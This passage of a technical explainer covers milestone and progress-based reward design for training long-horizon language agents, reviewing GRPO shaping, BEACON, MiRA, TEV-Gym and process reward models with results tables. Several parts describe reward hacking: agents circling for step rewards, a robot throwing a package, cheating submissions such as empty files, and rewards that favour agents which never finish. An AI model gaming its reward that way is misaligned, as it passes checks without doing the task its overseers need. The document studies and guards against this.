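For agents trained with GRPO, the theorem implies that shaping leaves the advantages unchanged when γ = 1 and the potential is zero at the end. All rollouts in a group start from the same state, s₀, so each receives the same total shaping reward, −Φ(s₀), whatever steps it took. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes this constant, and the constant doesn't affect the standard deviation it divides by.

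Suppose all eight attempts at the warehouse repair fail, but one completes four stages. That attempt earns +1 four times, then loses 4 when it ends and its potential returns to zero. Its total is 0, the same as that of an attempt that completed no stages. This cancellation protects the objective, but it also removes the difference between attempts that the trainer wanted to see.

A trainer could let the agent keep its potential at the end. The attempt that completed four stages would then outrank the others, but the objective would have changed. If each of the five stages is worth 0.2 and full success is worth 1 more, a risky approach that succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise completes nothing earns 0.6 on average. A cautious approach that always completes four stages and never succeeds earns 0.8, so training would favor it even though it never repairs the warehouse.

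Applying the shaping to individual steps can also solve the problem, but only if the trainer prevents the shaping terms from cancelling. If each step receives credit for everything that follows it, the later terms cancel again, leaving the final reward minus the potential of the state where the step began. In an all-fail group, steps taken from the starting position then get 0, while steps taken after some progress get negative credit because the attempt failed from a better position. Giving each step only the change in potential across it rewards progress even in a failed attempt, so loading the table earns +1 and rereading a file earns 0. This credit matches the step's true advantage only when Φ equals the agent's real expected result from each state. With any other potential, it depends on the designer's guess about which steps help.

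Many practitioners accept that risk. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a humanoid robot learning to run, observes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler bonuses that lack the guarantee.

### When subgoal rewards speed up learning

Even without a potential, a bonus is safer if the agent can earn it only once per attempt. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2022), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, studied subgoals of this kind, which they call one-way intermediate states. In the video game Pacman, for example, a food pellet disappears when eaten, so the player can't earn its reward twice. Zhai and colleagues cite OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2, among several projects that relied heavily on such rewards.

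Their theory measures learning by the number of passes of value iteration, a procedure that repeatedly updates the estimated value of every state by looking one step ahead. If the agent is rewarded only at the goal, information about that reward travels back one step per pass. In their example, the goal of a small maze is eight steps from the start, so finding a route takes eight passes. With rewards at two one-way checkpoints, it takes three, because information has to travel only from one checkpoint to the next. The speedup depends on the longest gap between checkpoints, so ten milestones bunched at the start of a task would help little with the rest.

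They also trained Pacman agents with four different reward schemes. Winning paid 10 and losing cost 10 in all of them.

| Extra reward | Wins after 500 episodes | After 1,000 | After 1,500 | After 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| 1 per pellet | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 per pellet | 57.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| 1 per pellet and 1 per move survived | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 12.9% |

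Rewarding pellets made learning much faster, but after 2,500 episodes the agent without extra rewards had nearly caught up. That fits the argument that learning from outcome rewards alone mainly takes more attempts. The survival reward hurt performance because the agent could collect it on every move. It learned to dodge the ghost instead of eating pellets, and the ghost eventually caught it.

Even one-way subgoals have a drawback when several routes lead to the goal. Zhai and colleagues show that the agent may then reach the goal sooner in training but settle for a longer route, because it heads for whichever subgoal is nearest. Their analysis also assumes that the goal remains reachable from every state, but an agent working on real files can break that assumption. For example, it could reach the milestone of tidying the customer table but overwrite the only copy of the sales records along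 the way, making the task impossible.

### BEACON: comparing attempts between milestones

Two systems from 2026 bring hand-written milestones to language agents. Wang, Yan and colleagues built the first, BEACON, to address two problems they measured in ordinary GRPO training (*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, 2026). When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the simulated household chores of ALFWorld, between 39% and 47% of its attempts completed at least one milestone and then failed, earning the same zero reward as attempts that completed none. They also looked at cases where several attempts took the same action in the same state. At the worst point in training, GRPO rewarded the action in one attempt and penalized it in another in over 40% of these cases.

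BEACON needs a detector, code that recognizes when the agent has completed a milestone. For ALFWorld, the detector searches the simulator's replies for events such as picking up or heating an object. In the WebShop simulation, it checks for page changes that bring the agent closer to the right product. ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, reports completed subgoals itself.

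The trainer cuts each rollout into segments that end at milestones. If milestone k falls at step t_k, each earlier step t in its segment receives

r = R × γ^(t_k − t)

where R is the reward for a milestone and γ is 0.95. Steps closer to the milestone therefore earn more, and steps after the last milestone earn nothing. The trainer then computes a segment advantage by subtracting a baseline, which is the average reward per step in that segment among the rollouts that reached the same milestone. It adds this segment advantage to the ordinary GRPO advantage, so the final outcome still counts.

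Suppose two warehouse agents both finish cleaning the records, one in two steps and the other in six, and both later fail the task. With R set to 1, their average rewards per step are 0.975 and 0.883, which gives a baseline of 0.929. The quick agent's two steps get credit of +0.02 and +0.07. The slow agent's first four steps get negative credit, starting at −0.16, and its last two get the same credit as the quick agent's. GRPO would give all eight steps zero credit because both agents fail the task.

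The comparison leaves out agents that never finished the cleaning, and their steps in that segment get a segment advantage of zero. Under this formula, the method mostly trains an agent to approach a milestone directly. It gives little overall credit for reaching the milestone rather than missing it, because the successful agents' positive and negative segment advantages largely cancel out.

Wang and colleagues trained models of two sizes and compared BEACON with GRPO and with GiGPO, which compares steps taken from identical states. "Long" tasks are those whose shortest solution takes more than seven actions.

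| Model and method | ALFWorld, all tasks | ALFWorld, long tasks | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GRPO | 72.8% | 53.5% | 21.1% | 56.8% |
| 1.5 billion, GiGPO | 86.1% | 79.5% | 25.8% | 65.0% |
| 1.5 billion, BEACON | 91.4% | 92.9% | 45.3% | 75.6% |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 77.6% | 64.7% | 49.1% | 66.1% |
| 7 billion, GiGPO | 90.8% | 79.2% | 53.4% | 72.8% |
| 7 billion, BEACON | 94.5% | 90.0% | 64.3% | 79.7% |

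BEACON also learned faster. On ALFWorld, the small model reached a 60% success rate by iteration 50 of training with BEACON and by iteration 120 with GRPO. With GRPO, nearly all samples had an advantage close to zero at first, and about 55% still did at iteration 150. With BEACON, the share fell from 45% to about 10%.

The baselines behind these apparently large gains are questionable. The GRPO score of 72.8% is the same published figure that exaggerated GACA's gain. Wang and colleagues say that they used identical settings for every method, so it is unclear why the two figures match. GACA also did better than BEACON on ALFWorld, with the same size of model and no milestones. Wang and colleagues ran each experiment with a single random seed and tested on 128 samples, so BEACON's lead over GiGPO on ALFWorld is about seven tasks. The "long" scores are identical to those for one type of chore,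 in which the agent must handle two objects, so they are weak evidence about the effect of length in general.

Comparisons within BEACON's setup are more informative. When Wang and colleagues cut the rollouts at random places instead of at milestones, the small model's ALFWorld score fell to 74.2%, barely above GRPO. In a separate test that hid half the milestones, the score fell only to 82.8%. The location of the cuts therefore matters a lot, but a designer doesn't have to find every milestone.

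They also removed the outcome from the calculation, leaving only the segment advantage. The WebShop score stayed fairly high, at 67.9%, but the ALFWorld score collapsed to 23.4%. So although milestones worked as a supplement to the final score, they failed badly as a replacement for it on ALFWorld. Wang and colleagues think the agent learned actions that reached a milestone and then led to failure. In WebShop, getting closer to the right product page is nearly the same as doing the task. Omitting agents that missed the milestone may have contributed too, because without the outcome, little in the calculation favors an attempt that gets further.

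The single runs may contain several points of noise. With γ = 1, every step in a completed segment earns the same reward, so the published formula gives a segment advantage of zero and BEACON should behave like GRPO. On ALFWorld the two scored about the same, with 71.8% for BEACON and 72.8% for GRPO. On WebShop, however, BEACON scored 64.1% and GRPO 56.8%, a difference that the formula can't explain.

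BEACON also assumes that once an agent reaches a milestone, the rest of the attempt depends on the state reached and hardly at all on how the agent got there. This assumption suits a milestone like picking up a mug, but it suits "the sales table is loaded" poorly if the detector doesn't check for duplicates, because two agents can pass that milestone while only one of them still has a chance of success. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is only approximate when an agent uses up time or other limited resources along the way.

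### MiRA: learning a measure of progress from subgoals

In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) first sorted the failures of existing agents that use websites. The most common problem, accounting for 42% to 49% of the failures of several models, was getting stuck partway, for instance by repeating the same few clicks. This suggested that rewarding agents for moving on to the next subgoal might help.

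The subgoals in the MiRA method are only partly written by hand. People wrote two examples of tasks broken into subgoals for each category of website and refined the instructions, and the large model Gemini-2.5-pro then wrote the subgoals for each task. For the request to open the first item on a GitLab to-do list, the subgoals are to log in, go to the list, review it and open the first item. Gemini-2.5-pro also checks which subgoals an attempt has completed.

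The team tested whether these subgoals tracked success. When one successful and one failed attempt were picked at random, the successful one had completed a larger share of its subgoals about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. But the subgoals defined success poorly. About 40% of successful attempts skipped at least one subgoal, and about 21% of the attempts that completed every subgoal still failed. The attempts came from an agent already trained with MiRA, so the agreement may be weaker for a new agent.

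To turn subgoals into rewards, the team first gives each step of a successful attempt a progress label between 0 and 1. The label rises in a straight line from one completed subgoal to the next. Suppose an attempt has three subgoals, completes the first at step 2 and the second at step 4, and ends at step 9. Step 3 is halfway between the first two subgoals, so its label is 0.5. The label then rises from 0.67 at step 4 to 1 at step 9, even if the agent completes the last subgoal before step 9, so that concluding steps such as checking the page also count as progress. Step 7 is three-fifths of the way from step 4 to step 9, so its label is 0.87.

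A second network, the potential critic, learns to predict these labels from the task, the agent's past actions and the current page. During training, each step then earns

r′ = r + α × [P(s′) − P(s)]

where r is the ordinary reward, P is the predicted progress and α sets the strength of the shaping. This resembles the formula of Ng and colleagues, but it leaves out the discount and doesn't reset the potential to zero at the end. A failed attempt that got further can therefore earn more in total. The DeepMind team openly gives up the strict guarantee in exchange for a signal that the agent can learn from, and relies on a separate critic, trained only on final success, to keep the agent aimed at the whole task.

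MiRA computes each step's advantage by mixing two estimates instead of using GRPO. One estimate looks a single step ahead, and the other adds up all the rewards to the end of the attempt. The one-step estimate preserves the credit for individual progress that would otherwise cancel out. Training alternates between collecting attempts and updating the model, and each round adds new tasks based on the previous round's failures.

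The team tested the trained agents on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on five kinds of website. A 12-billion-parameter model, Gemma 3, succeeded as follows:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| Imitating demonstrations | 30.9% |
| Imitation, then DigiRL (final outcomes only) | 33.3% |
| Imitation, then WebRL (final outcomes and new tasks based on failures) | 35.1% |
| Imitation, then MiRA without the potential critic | about 35% |
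| Imitation, then full MiRA | 43.0% |

The demonstrations contributed most to the improvement from 6.4% to 43.0%. The subgoal rewards added about eight points, based on the comparison without the potential critic, which isolates their effect much better than the overall improvement does. Each of those ablation scores is an average of three trials, so this evidence is firmer than BEACON's single runs. The benefit varied by site. Compared with WebRL on the same model, MiRA scored 13 points higher on GitLab and 14 points higher on a shop-administration site, both of which have tasks that follow strict procedures, but no higher on maps. The best rival, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained with WebRL, scored 38.8%, or about seven tasks fewer than MiRA.

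Training with better intermediate rewards also changed how the agent failed. It got stuck in about 21% of cases, down from about 33% after imitation, but it stopped at the wrong place more often, in about 31% of cases. The team attributes part of this increase to the outcome reward, because the model that judged final success during training often accepted the right page without checking the answer.

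Subgoals can also help without any training. When the team gave Gemini-2.5-pro the subgoals as a checklist to consult while working, the model's success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%. Milestones therefore help partly by giving the agent a better plan, which it can use without being rewarded for following it.

Neither form of help solves the problem of getting started. The DeepMind team notes that an agent that never reaches the first subgoal earns no shaping reward, so its training depends on the final outcome alone. Milestones can provide a useful signal earlier, but someone has to choose a first milestone that the agent can reach.

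### Somebody has to write the detector

BEACON's three detectors worked in different ways, and none of them would recognize progress in the warehouse repair. Wang, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that each detector requires knowledge of its environment, and that the approach may not work where a task has no clear subgoals or the software can't verify them. The designer must also choose how far apart to place the milestones. With too few, BEACON becomes almost the same as GRPO, and with too many, the comparisons between segments become noisy. A designer can make these choices for one simulator, but each new type of task adds work unless the program that creates the task can also compute its milestones.

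Rewards are also harder to specify by hand when the parts of a task can be done in any order. One way to specify them is a reward machine, a diagram of states and transitions that records what the agent has finished and what it should earn next. The five warehouse stages have a fixed order, so their diagram needs six states, from nothing done to everything done. If an agent must correct ten independent customer records in any order, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of finished and unfinished records, and with twenty records there are over a million.

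The designer can shrink the diagram by storing a count of corrected records instead of each separate combination. For ten records, the count needs only 11 values, and it can serve directly as a potential. But every correction then earns the same credit, even if correcting one customer's address first makes three other records easier to match. The count alone also doesn't show whether an agent has corrected a new record or changed the same one twice, so the detector still has to track each record separately.

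## Generating the milestones together with the task

A program that creates a task can save people most of the work of writing milestones by hand if it starts from the finished result. It builds a correct data warehouse first, derives the damaged files from it, and keeps the correct version for grading. It can then compare the agent's unfinished database with the correct one at any point in an attempt.

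Hu and colleagues at Adobe Research and the University of California, Los Angeles, used this method to build TEV-Gym, the collection that includes the warehouse example. Its 1,170 tasks cover software engineering, data engineering, AI research, mathematics, security, cloud infrastructure and quantum computing. A typical task has six stages and gives the agent 12 files.

### Building the warehouse backward

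The program that creates the warehouse tasks works in five steps:

1. It builds the correct world. From a random seed and a size setting, it invents a retailer's customers, products and transactions, and checks that the tables fit together. It also decides exactly which records it will damage later, and how.
2. It lays out the workflow as a graph of stages and dependencies. Reconciling the sales and tidying the customer and product tables can happen in either order, but both must come before loading the sales. The longest chain of dependent stages is the task's horizon.
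3. It writes the clean data into files, then reads them back to confirm that they reproduce the original world exactly.
4. It damages the files as planned, for example by duplicating records or renaming columns. All of the damage must be reversible, so that the agent can work out the right answer from the files it receives.
5. It writes the agent's instructions and a set of hidden tests. Some tests make harmless changes to a correct answer, which must still pass. Others use plausible but outdated results, which must fail.

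An accounting task built in the same way illustrates reversible damage. A fictitious company's cash is listed as $239 million in its original annual report, $243 million in an amended report, and $246 million in a separate data feed. The agent also receives a policy document stating that the data feed overrides the reports. The program introduced errors only into sources that are overridden under the policy, so an agent that follows the policy will always recover the true figure.

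Coding agents helped write these programs, and Hu and colleagues reviewed the specifications. Once a program exists, producing another task from it takes a median of 30 seconds of computing time and requires no calls to a language model. The same program can make the task larger. The warehouse ranges from 30 customers and 48 transactions a month to 480 customers and 960 transactions.

### Scoring a half-finished warehouse

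To measure progress, the program divides the finished output into checkable parts, which Hu and colleagues call nodes. Each node v has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The potential of a workspace s is

Φ(s) = w₁c₁(s) + w₂c₂(s) + … + wₙcₙ(s)

where cᵥ(s) is the lowest score, from 0 to 1, among node v and everything that it depends on. A node therefore can't earn more credit than the weakest part beneath it.

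Suppose the agent has loaded the customers and products correctly but only some of the sales. It has calculated the right totals directly from the source files and hasn't started on the summaries. The table uses a simplified set of nodes with invented weights.

| Node | Weight | Own score | Score after checking prerequisites | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database opens and has the right structure | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
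| Customers and products | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Sales | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Links between tables | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Totals | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Summary files | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The potential is 0.54. Without the prerequisite rule it would be 0.72, because the agent would get full credit for totals that don't match its own database.

The rule can also delay credit. If the agent now completes the sales table, the potential jumps from 0.54 to 0.90. Half of that increase comes from the links and totals, which the agent had already finished. The score depends only on the output files, so an agent that has written a correct repair script but not yet run it gets no credit for the script.

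A task enters the collection only if it passes several automatic checks. The program tries 14 ways of cheating, such as submitting empty files or copying the input, and each must score 0. The potential must rise to 1 as a reference solution progresses and fall if someone destroys finished work. Two separately written solutions must produce identical files. The progress scorer and the final verifier share no code, so a bug in one won't necessarily appear in the other. These checks protect against known tricks and coding errors, but the scorer and verifier could still encode the same misunderstanding of what the task requires.

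### Turning progress into a reward

An attempt receives

R = (1 if it passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ(final workspace)

The half-finished warehouse would earn 0.135. A successful attempt earns 1.25, and a failed one can earn at most 0.25.

Hu and colleagues reach this formula by giving each step a reward of 0.25 times the change in potential. The intermediate values cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, and the starting workspace has a potential of 0, so only the final workspace affects the total. Two agents that build the same database by different routes therefore get the same reward.

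The final potential isn't reset to zero, so the reward can rank failed attempts. Hu and colleagues tested this on 24 groups of eight attempts at the warehouse repair. A model with 27 billion parameters made half of the attempts before training and half after. All 192 attempts failed, but the potential varied within every group. In one attempt, the trained model built a complete warehouse but never submitted it, so the attempt earned 0.25.

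The total reward doesn't show which step produced the progress. Hu and colleagues recover part of that information by crediting each turn with the reward collected from that turn onward, minus the group's average at the same turn. Suppose a group has two failed attempts, each three turns long. Agent A inspects a file, loads a table that raises the potential by 0.6, and then rereads a file. Agent B makes no progress.

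| Turn | A's reward from here on | B's reward from here on | A's advantage | B's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A inspects a file | 0.15 | 0 | +0.075 | −0.075 |
| 2. A loads the table | 0.15 | 0 | +0.075 | −0.075 |
| 3. A rereads a file | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The useless reread at the end gets no credit, which is better than giving the whole attempt one score. But the inspection in the first turn gets as much credit as loading the table, whether or not it helped.

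Comparing attempts at the same turn can also penalize an agent for being ahead. Suppose attempts A and B both end at a potential of 0.6, but A gets there by turn 5 and B only at turn 15. At turn 10, A's potential won't rise any further, while B's will still rise by 0.15, so A's action gets a negative advantage and B's gets a positive one.

### When partial credit beats completion

Keeping the final potential deliberately changes the objective, so training can favor a cautious agent over one that succeeds more often. The small weight on progress limits this risk but doesn't remove it. For example, a cautious agent that never passes but always stops at a potential of 0.95 earns about 0.24 per attempt. A bolder agent that passes 18% of the time and otherwise produces nothing earns 0.18 × 1.25, or about 0.23, so training would favor the cautious agent.

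Hu and colleagues work out when this can happen. If the less successful agent passes with probability p₁ and the more successful one with probability p₂, the reward can favor the first only if

p₂ − p₁ < 0.2 × (1 − p₁)

The reversal is therefore impossible when the success rates differ by at least 20 percentage points. It also requires the worse agent to reach nearly all the milestones when it fails and the better agent to reach almost none when it fails, which may be rare.

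Twenty points is still a wide margin for these tasks, because the untrained 27-billion-parameter model solves only about 3% of them. In the worst case, a 3% success rate could receive a higher reward than a 22% one. Hu and colleagues argue that their results would show any such distortion, because they measure how often the agent passes the strict verifier. The pass rates do provide that check, but some of their comparisons rely more on average scores that include partial credit.

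### Results on subsets of the benchmarks

Hu and colleagues trained the 27-billion-parameter model on the whole collection, running 24 attempts at each of eight tasks per training step. They also applied the method to a 320-billion-parameter model. They tested both models on Terminal-Bench, a series of benchmarks in which agents use a command line. They also tested the smaller model on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks written by experts.

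| Test | Model size | Solved per attempt, before and after training | Solved within five attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam, 18 tasks | 27 billion | 12% → 16% | 17% → 28% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0, 22 of 74 tasks | 27 billion | 9% → 14% | 24% → 27% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0, 22 of 74 tasks | 320 billion | 20% → 27% | 50% → 55% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, 18 of 66 tasks | 27 billion | 4% → 10% | 19% → 25% |
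| Terminal-Bench 4.0, 18 of 66 tasks | 320 billion | 29% → 37% | 56% → 56% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, all 89 tasks | 27 billion | 76% → 79% | 86% → 88% |

The improvements are consistent, but the test sets are small. On Agents' Last Exam, training raised the number of tasks the 27-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts from three to five. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, two of the strongest commercial models, also solved five each, and the claim that the small model matches them is based on this result. On single attempts, both commercial models succeed 28% of the time and the trained model 16%.

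The 18 tasks from Agents' Last Exam are the computing and mathematics tasks that can run in the team's software. For Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0, the team asked Claude which tasks belonged to the same field and kept the ones its software could run. Other models' success rates on these subsets correlate closely with their success rates on the full benchmarks (0.96 and 0.97). The subsets are therefore fairly good for comparing general-purpose models, but a model trained on computing and mathematics may improve less on the tasks the team left out.

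The training tasks also closely resemble some of the test tasks. Agents' Last Exam includes cleaning up a retail warehouse, cutting a cloud-computing bill and merging the saved parts of an AI model, and TEV-Gym generates training tasks of all three kinds. No training prompt shares eight consecutive words with a test task, so the agent didn't train on the test questions. But the Terminal-Bench results are better evidence that its skills transfer, because the team didn't design the training tasks around those benchmarks.

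### Separating the reward from the data

These results combine the effects of new tasks and a new reward. To separate the two effects, Hu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested it on the 18 tasks from Agents' Last Exam. The average score includes partial credit from the benchmark's own graders.

| Training tasks and reward | Average score | Solved per attempt | Solved within five attempts | GPU-hours per training step |
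|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | – |
| Tasks written by a language model, outcome reward | 0.23 | 6% | 6% | 11.8 |
| TEV-Gym tasks with a verifier written by a language model, outcome reward | 0.24 | 4% | 6% | 22.3 |
| TEV-Gym, outcome reward | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | 16.7 |
| TEV-Gym, progress reward with one average for all turns | 0.28 | 6% | 6% | 10.9 |
| TEV-Gym, whole potential paid every turn | 0.29 | 6% | 6% | 9.7 |
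| TEV-Gym, full method | 0.29 | 7% | 11% | 9.0 |

The new tasks alone left the average score at 0.25. Changing only the reward raised it to 0.29. In this experiment, the improvement over the untrained model therefore came from rewarding progress, although the agent needed the TEV-Gym tasks to receive that reward.

The evidence that the agent completed more tasks is much weaker. The increase from 6% to 11% within five attempts is one extra task out of 18, in a single training run. A score that gives partial credit improved more clearly, but an agent rewarded for partial progress could raise that score without finishing more tasks.

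The saving in computing time is clearer. The full method used 9.0 GPU-hours per training step, compared with 16.7 for the outcome reward, because the trainer replaces groups in which all the scores are equal, and these are less common when the reward distinguishes between failures. The outcome-only run already used two of the main remedies that supporters of outcome rewards recommend, since it made 24 attempts per task and replaced groups with equal scores.

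Giving the agent the whole potential as reward every turn matched the full method's average score. But an agent that reaches a good state then keeps receiving reward while it stays there, and Hu and colleagues found that more attempts ran out of space before submitting anything.

The paper reports no test scores for a 27-billion-parameter model trained on TEV-Gym with outcome rewards alone, so it is unclear how much of the larger model's improvement came from the progress reward.

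### Asking a language model to write the reward

Many existing environments have no hidden correct world behind them. A language model can still write code that rewards progress there, but it has to infer what counts as progress from the instructions and the available measurements.

Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, established this approach for simulated robots. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an evolutionary search. A language model writes several reward functions, a separate robot agent trains on each, and the system keeps the best. The language model then revises them using statistics such as how much reward each part of the code produced. These statistics don't show how the robot behaved. In one test, a humanoid robot was supposed to push a package to a target, but Eureka's rewards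 trained it to throw the package there.

The Reward Design Agent adds video to this loop. A model that can interpret images divides the instructions into subtasks and writes reward code for each. After the robot is trained with this code, the model uses recordings of the robot to score each subtask from 0 to 1 and explain what went wrong. It then revises both the subtasks and the code, usually over five rounds.

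On the package task, the robot first learned to push the box by leaning its torso against it. The model detected that the hands were barely touching the box and rewrote the code to multiply the reward for moving the box by the contact measured at the hand with the weaker contact. The robot then earned no reward for moving the box without using both hands. This works much like TEV-Gym's prerequisite rule, except that a model inferred the prerequisite from a failure.

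Lee and colleagues compared the method with Eureka and with the human-written rewards that came with two sets of robot tasks. On 12 tabletop tasks, the method succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 87% for Eureka and 74% for the human-written rewards. On four humanoid tasks, it succeeded slightly less often than Eureka but scored much higher for following the instructions (0.70 versus 0.47). GPT-4.1 assigned that score from videos, and GPT-5 had designed the rewards, so some of the advantage may reflect judgments the two models share.

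This search also takes a lot of computation, because every candidate reward requires a full training run. On the tabletop tasks, each round tried four candidates and trained for 50 million simulated steps. If each candidate used the full amount, five rounds would take a billion steps for a single task. That may be practical in a fast robot simulator, but not for language agents whose attempts take many minutes each.

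Subtask rewards can also interfere with each other. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it at the basket.

### When the written reward makes things worse

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested rewards written by a language model in 13 environments, nine of them small grid worlds and four of them simulated robots. They compared a reward written in one try with one that the model could revise up to three times after seeing short training runs. Selected grid-world results, averaged over ten runs, were as follows:

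| Task | No added reward | Written once | Revised | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8: find a key, open a door, reach a goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor: find a key and get through a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| FourRooms: find a goal across four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| LavaGap: cross a room while avoiding lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
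| BlockedUnlockPickup: move a ball, find a key, open a door, take a box | 0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

The agents did best without any added reward in FourRooms and LavaGap, though the margin over the human-written reward in LavaGap was well within the noise. In both tasks, the agent already reached the goal fairly often, so it had less to gain from intermediate rewards, which could still mislead it. The largest improvements came in tasks where success was rare but the subgoals were clear. Even among these tasks, added rewards weren't always enough, and no method reached 1% on BlockedUnlockPickup.

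Two kinds of mistake recurred. One was misunderstanding the environment, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. The other was rewarding routine activity too much. In DoorKey, one reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding only about 5% of the time. The bicycle agent from 1998 had learned to ride in circles for a similar reason.

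Revision also helped less than the table suggests, because the revision prompts included warnings about common mistakes that the original prompt lacked. Wang and colleagues tested the benefit of revision with three models on two tasks, this time including the same warnings from the start. None of the six differences remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The warnings may therefore explain much of the improvement.

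The diagnostic system could make the reward worse. It flagged possible reward hacking whenever an agent earned a high reward without succeeding. For the running and hopping robots, the environment never recorded success, so the warning appeared every time and the model removed useful parts of the reward. On the hopping task, training for the same total number of episodes without any added reward produced an average score of 882, compared with 525 for the revised reward.

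These experiments used small control agents rather than language models that operate software, so their percentages don't apply to long agent tasks. They still show that code can compute a progress score perfectly and reward the wrong thing. TEV-Gym reduces that risk by comparing the agent's work with a known answer, but this only works for tasks whose answer the program can set in advance.

### Tasks without a known answer

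Hu and colleagues began with descriptions of real tasks and excluded those for which a program couldn't have the correct answer in advance. They also excluded tasks involving live services, specialized GPU programming, large software toolchains, audio, or vision, as well as open-ended requests to improve something.

More engineering could remove some of these exclusions. One TEV-Gym task already includes a screenshot of a billing page that the agent must read. Open-ended improvement is harder to include because nobody can build the best possible result first and then work backward from it. The same applies to unsolved mathematical problems, although Hu and colleagues give them as a reason for building long-running agents. A program can create practice problems from known solutions, but this method can't score progress towards a proof that nobody has found.

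A program can sometimes turn an open-ended job into one with a known answer by specifying the method. In another of Hu and colleagues' tasks, an agent must control the cooling of a simulated building. The instructions fix the thermal model, the electricity prices and the weight given to comfort, and the grader compares the agent's files with the result of that procedure. A different controller would lose points even if it kept the building comfortable for less money.

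The accounting task removes a similar choice by supplying a policy that specifies which source to trust. In a real company, making that decision may be most of the work, and two competent accountants may disagree. Some information in a real retailer's files may also be unrecoverable, and there is no undamaged copy to grade the repair against.

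## Training a model to score each step

A trainer who has no answer key can collect examples of good and bad steps and train a model to tell them apart. This model, called a process reward model (PRM), reads the task, the attempt so far and the latest step, then scores that step. It needs no hand-written detector, and it can score steps even when every attempt at a task fails. DeepSeek gave up on this approach for reasoning, partly because automatic step labels were unsatisfactory. Much of the research on PRMs is about how to get better labels and what they should measure.

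### Three meanings of a good step

A PRM can predict whether a step is correct, how likely the agent is to succeed from that point, or how much the step changed that likelihood. The likelihood of success after a step is its Q-value, and the change is its advantage. Suppose the warehouse agent starts with a 20% chance of success and takes five steps, with invented probabilities:

| Step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
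|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists the files and finds duplicate records | Yes | 40% | +20 points |
| 2. Rereads a file it has already inspected | Yes | 40% | 0 |
| 3. Queries a column that doesn't exist, and gets an error message listing the real names | No | 60% | +20 points |
| 4. Removes the duplicates | Yes | 80% | +20 points |
| 5. Checks every total by hand, using up most of its remaining turns | Yes | 65% | −15 points |

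A model that scores correctness penalizes only step 3, although the error message helped the agent. A model that scores the chance of success rates step 5 above step 1, because the agent was already in a strong position by then. A model that scores the change in that chance rates step 5 worst, because it was the only step that lowered it.

The last two targets always rank two actions in the same situation the same way, since both actions start from the same chance of success. The targets differ in what they encourage when the trainer gives a reward at every step. Using the chance of success itself as that reward encourages an agent to linger in a promising state, much as giving TEV-Gym's whole potential every turn did.

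Some labels combine correctness and usefulness. *VersaPRM* (2025) counts a sound step as good even if it leads in the wrong direction, but rates a correct step as only "OK" if it is redundant.

### Labels from people

DeepMind's *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first detailed comparison of the two kinds of feedback. It used grade-school math problems and a model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained two scorers, which both gave a score after every step. The "outcome-supervised" scorer estimated the chance that the final answer would be right, and the "process-supervised" scorer predicted whether all the steps so far were correct.

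For the second scorer, annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution. Every step before it counted as correct, and every step from there on as incorrect. After cleaning, this gave 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

The table shows how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a faulty step. In each case, the model wrote 96 solutions and a scorer helped pick one.

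| Training | Scorer used to pick the answer | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for final answers, starting from five examples | Outcome | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Rewarded by the outcome scorer, starting from five examples | Outcome | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Outcome | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Process | 14.1% | 3.5% |
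| Imitation, then rewarded by the outcome scorer | Outcome | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then rewarded by the process scorer | Process | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The human step labels made little difference to the final answers, or to the reasoning once the model had an outcome scorer and human-written solutions to imitate. The annotators disagreed about faulty steps often enough that differences of a point or two mean little. Uesato and colleagues unexpectedly found that the results were similar because the outcome scorer's predictions matched the human step labels better than they matched the final results it had learned from. In a short arithmetic problem, a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, so learning to predict wrong answers comes close to learning to spot mistakes.

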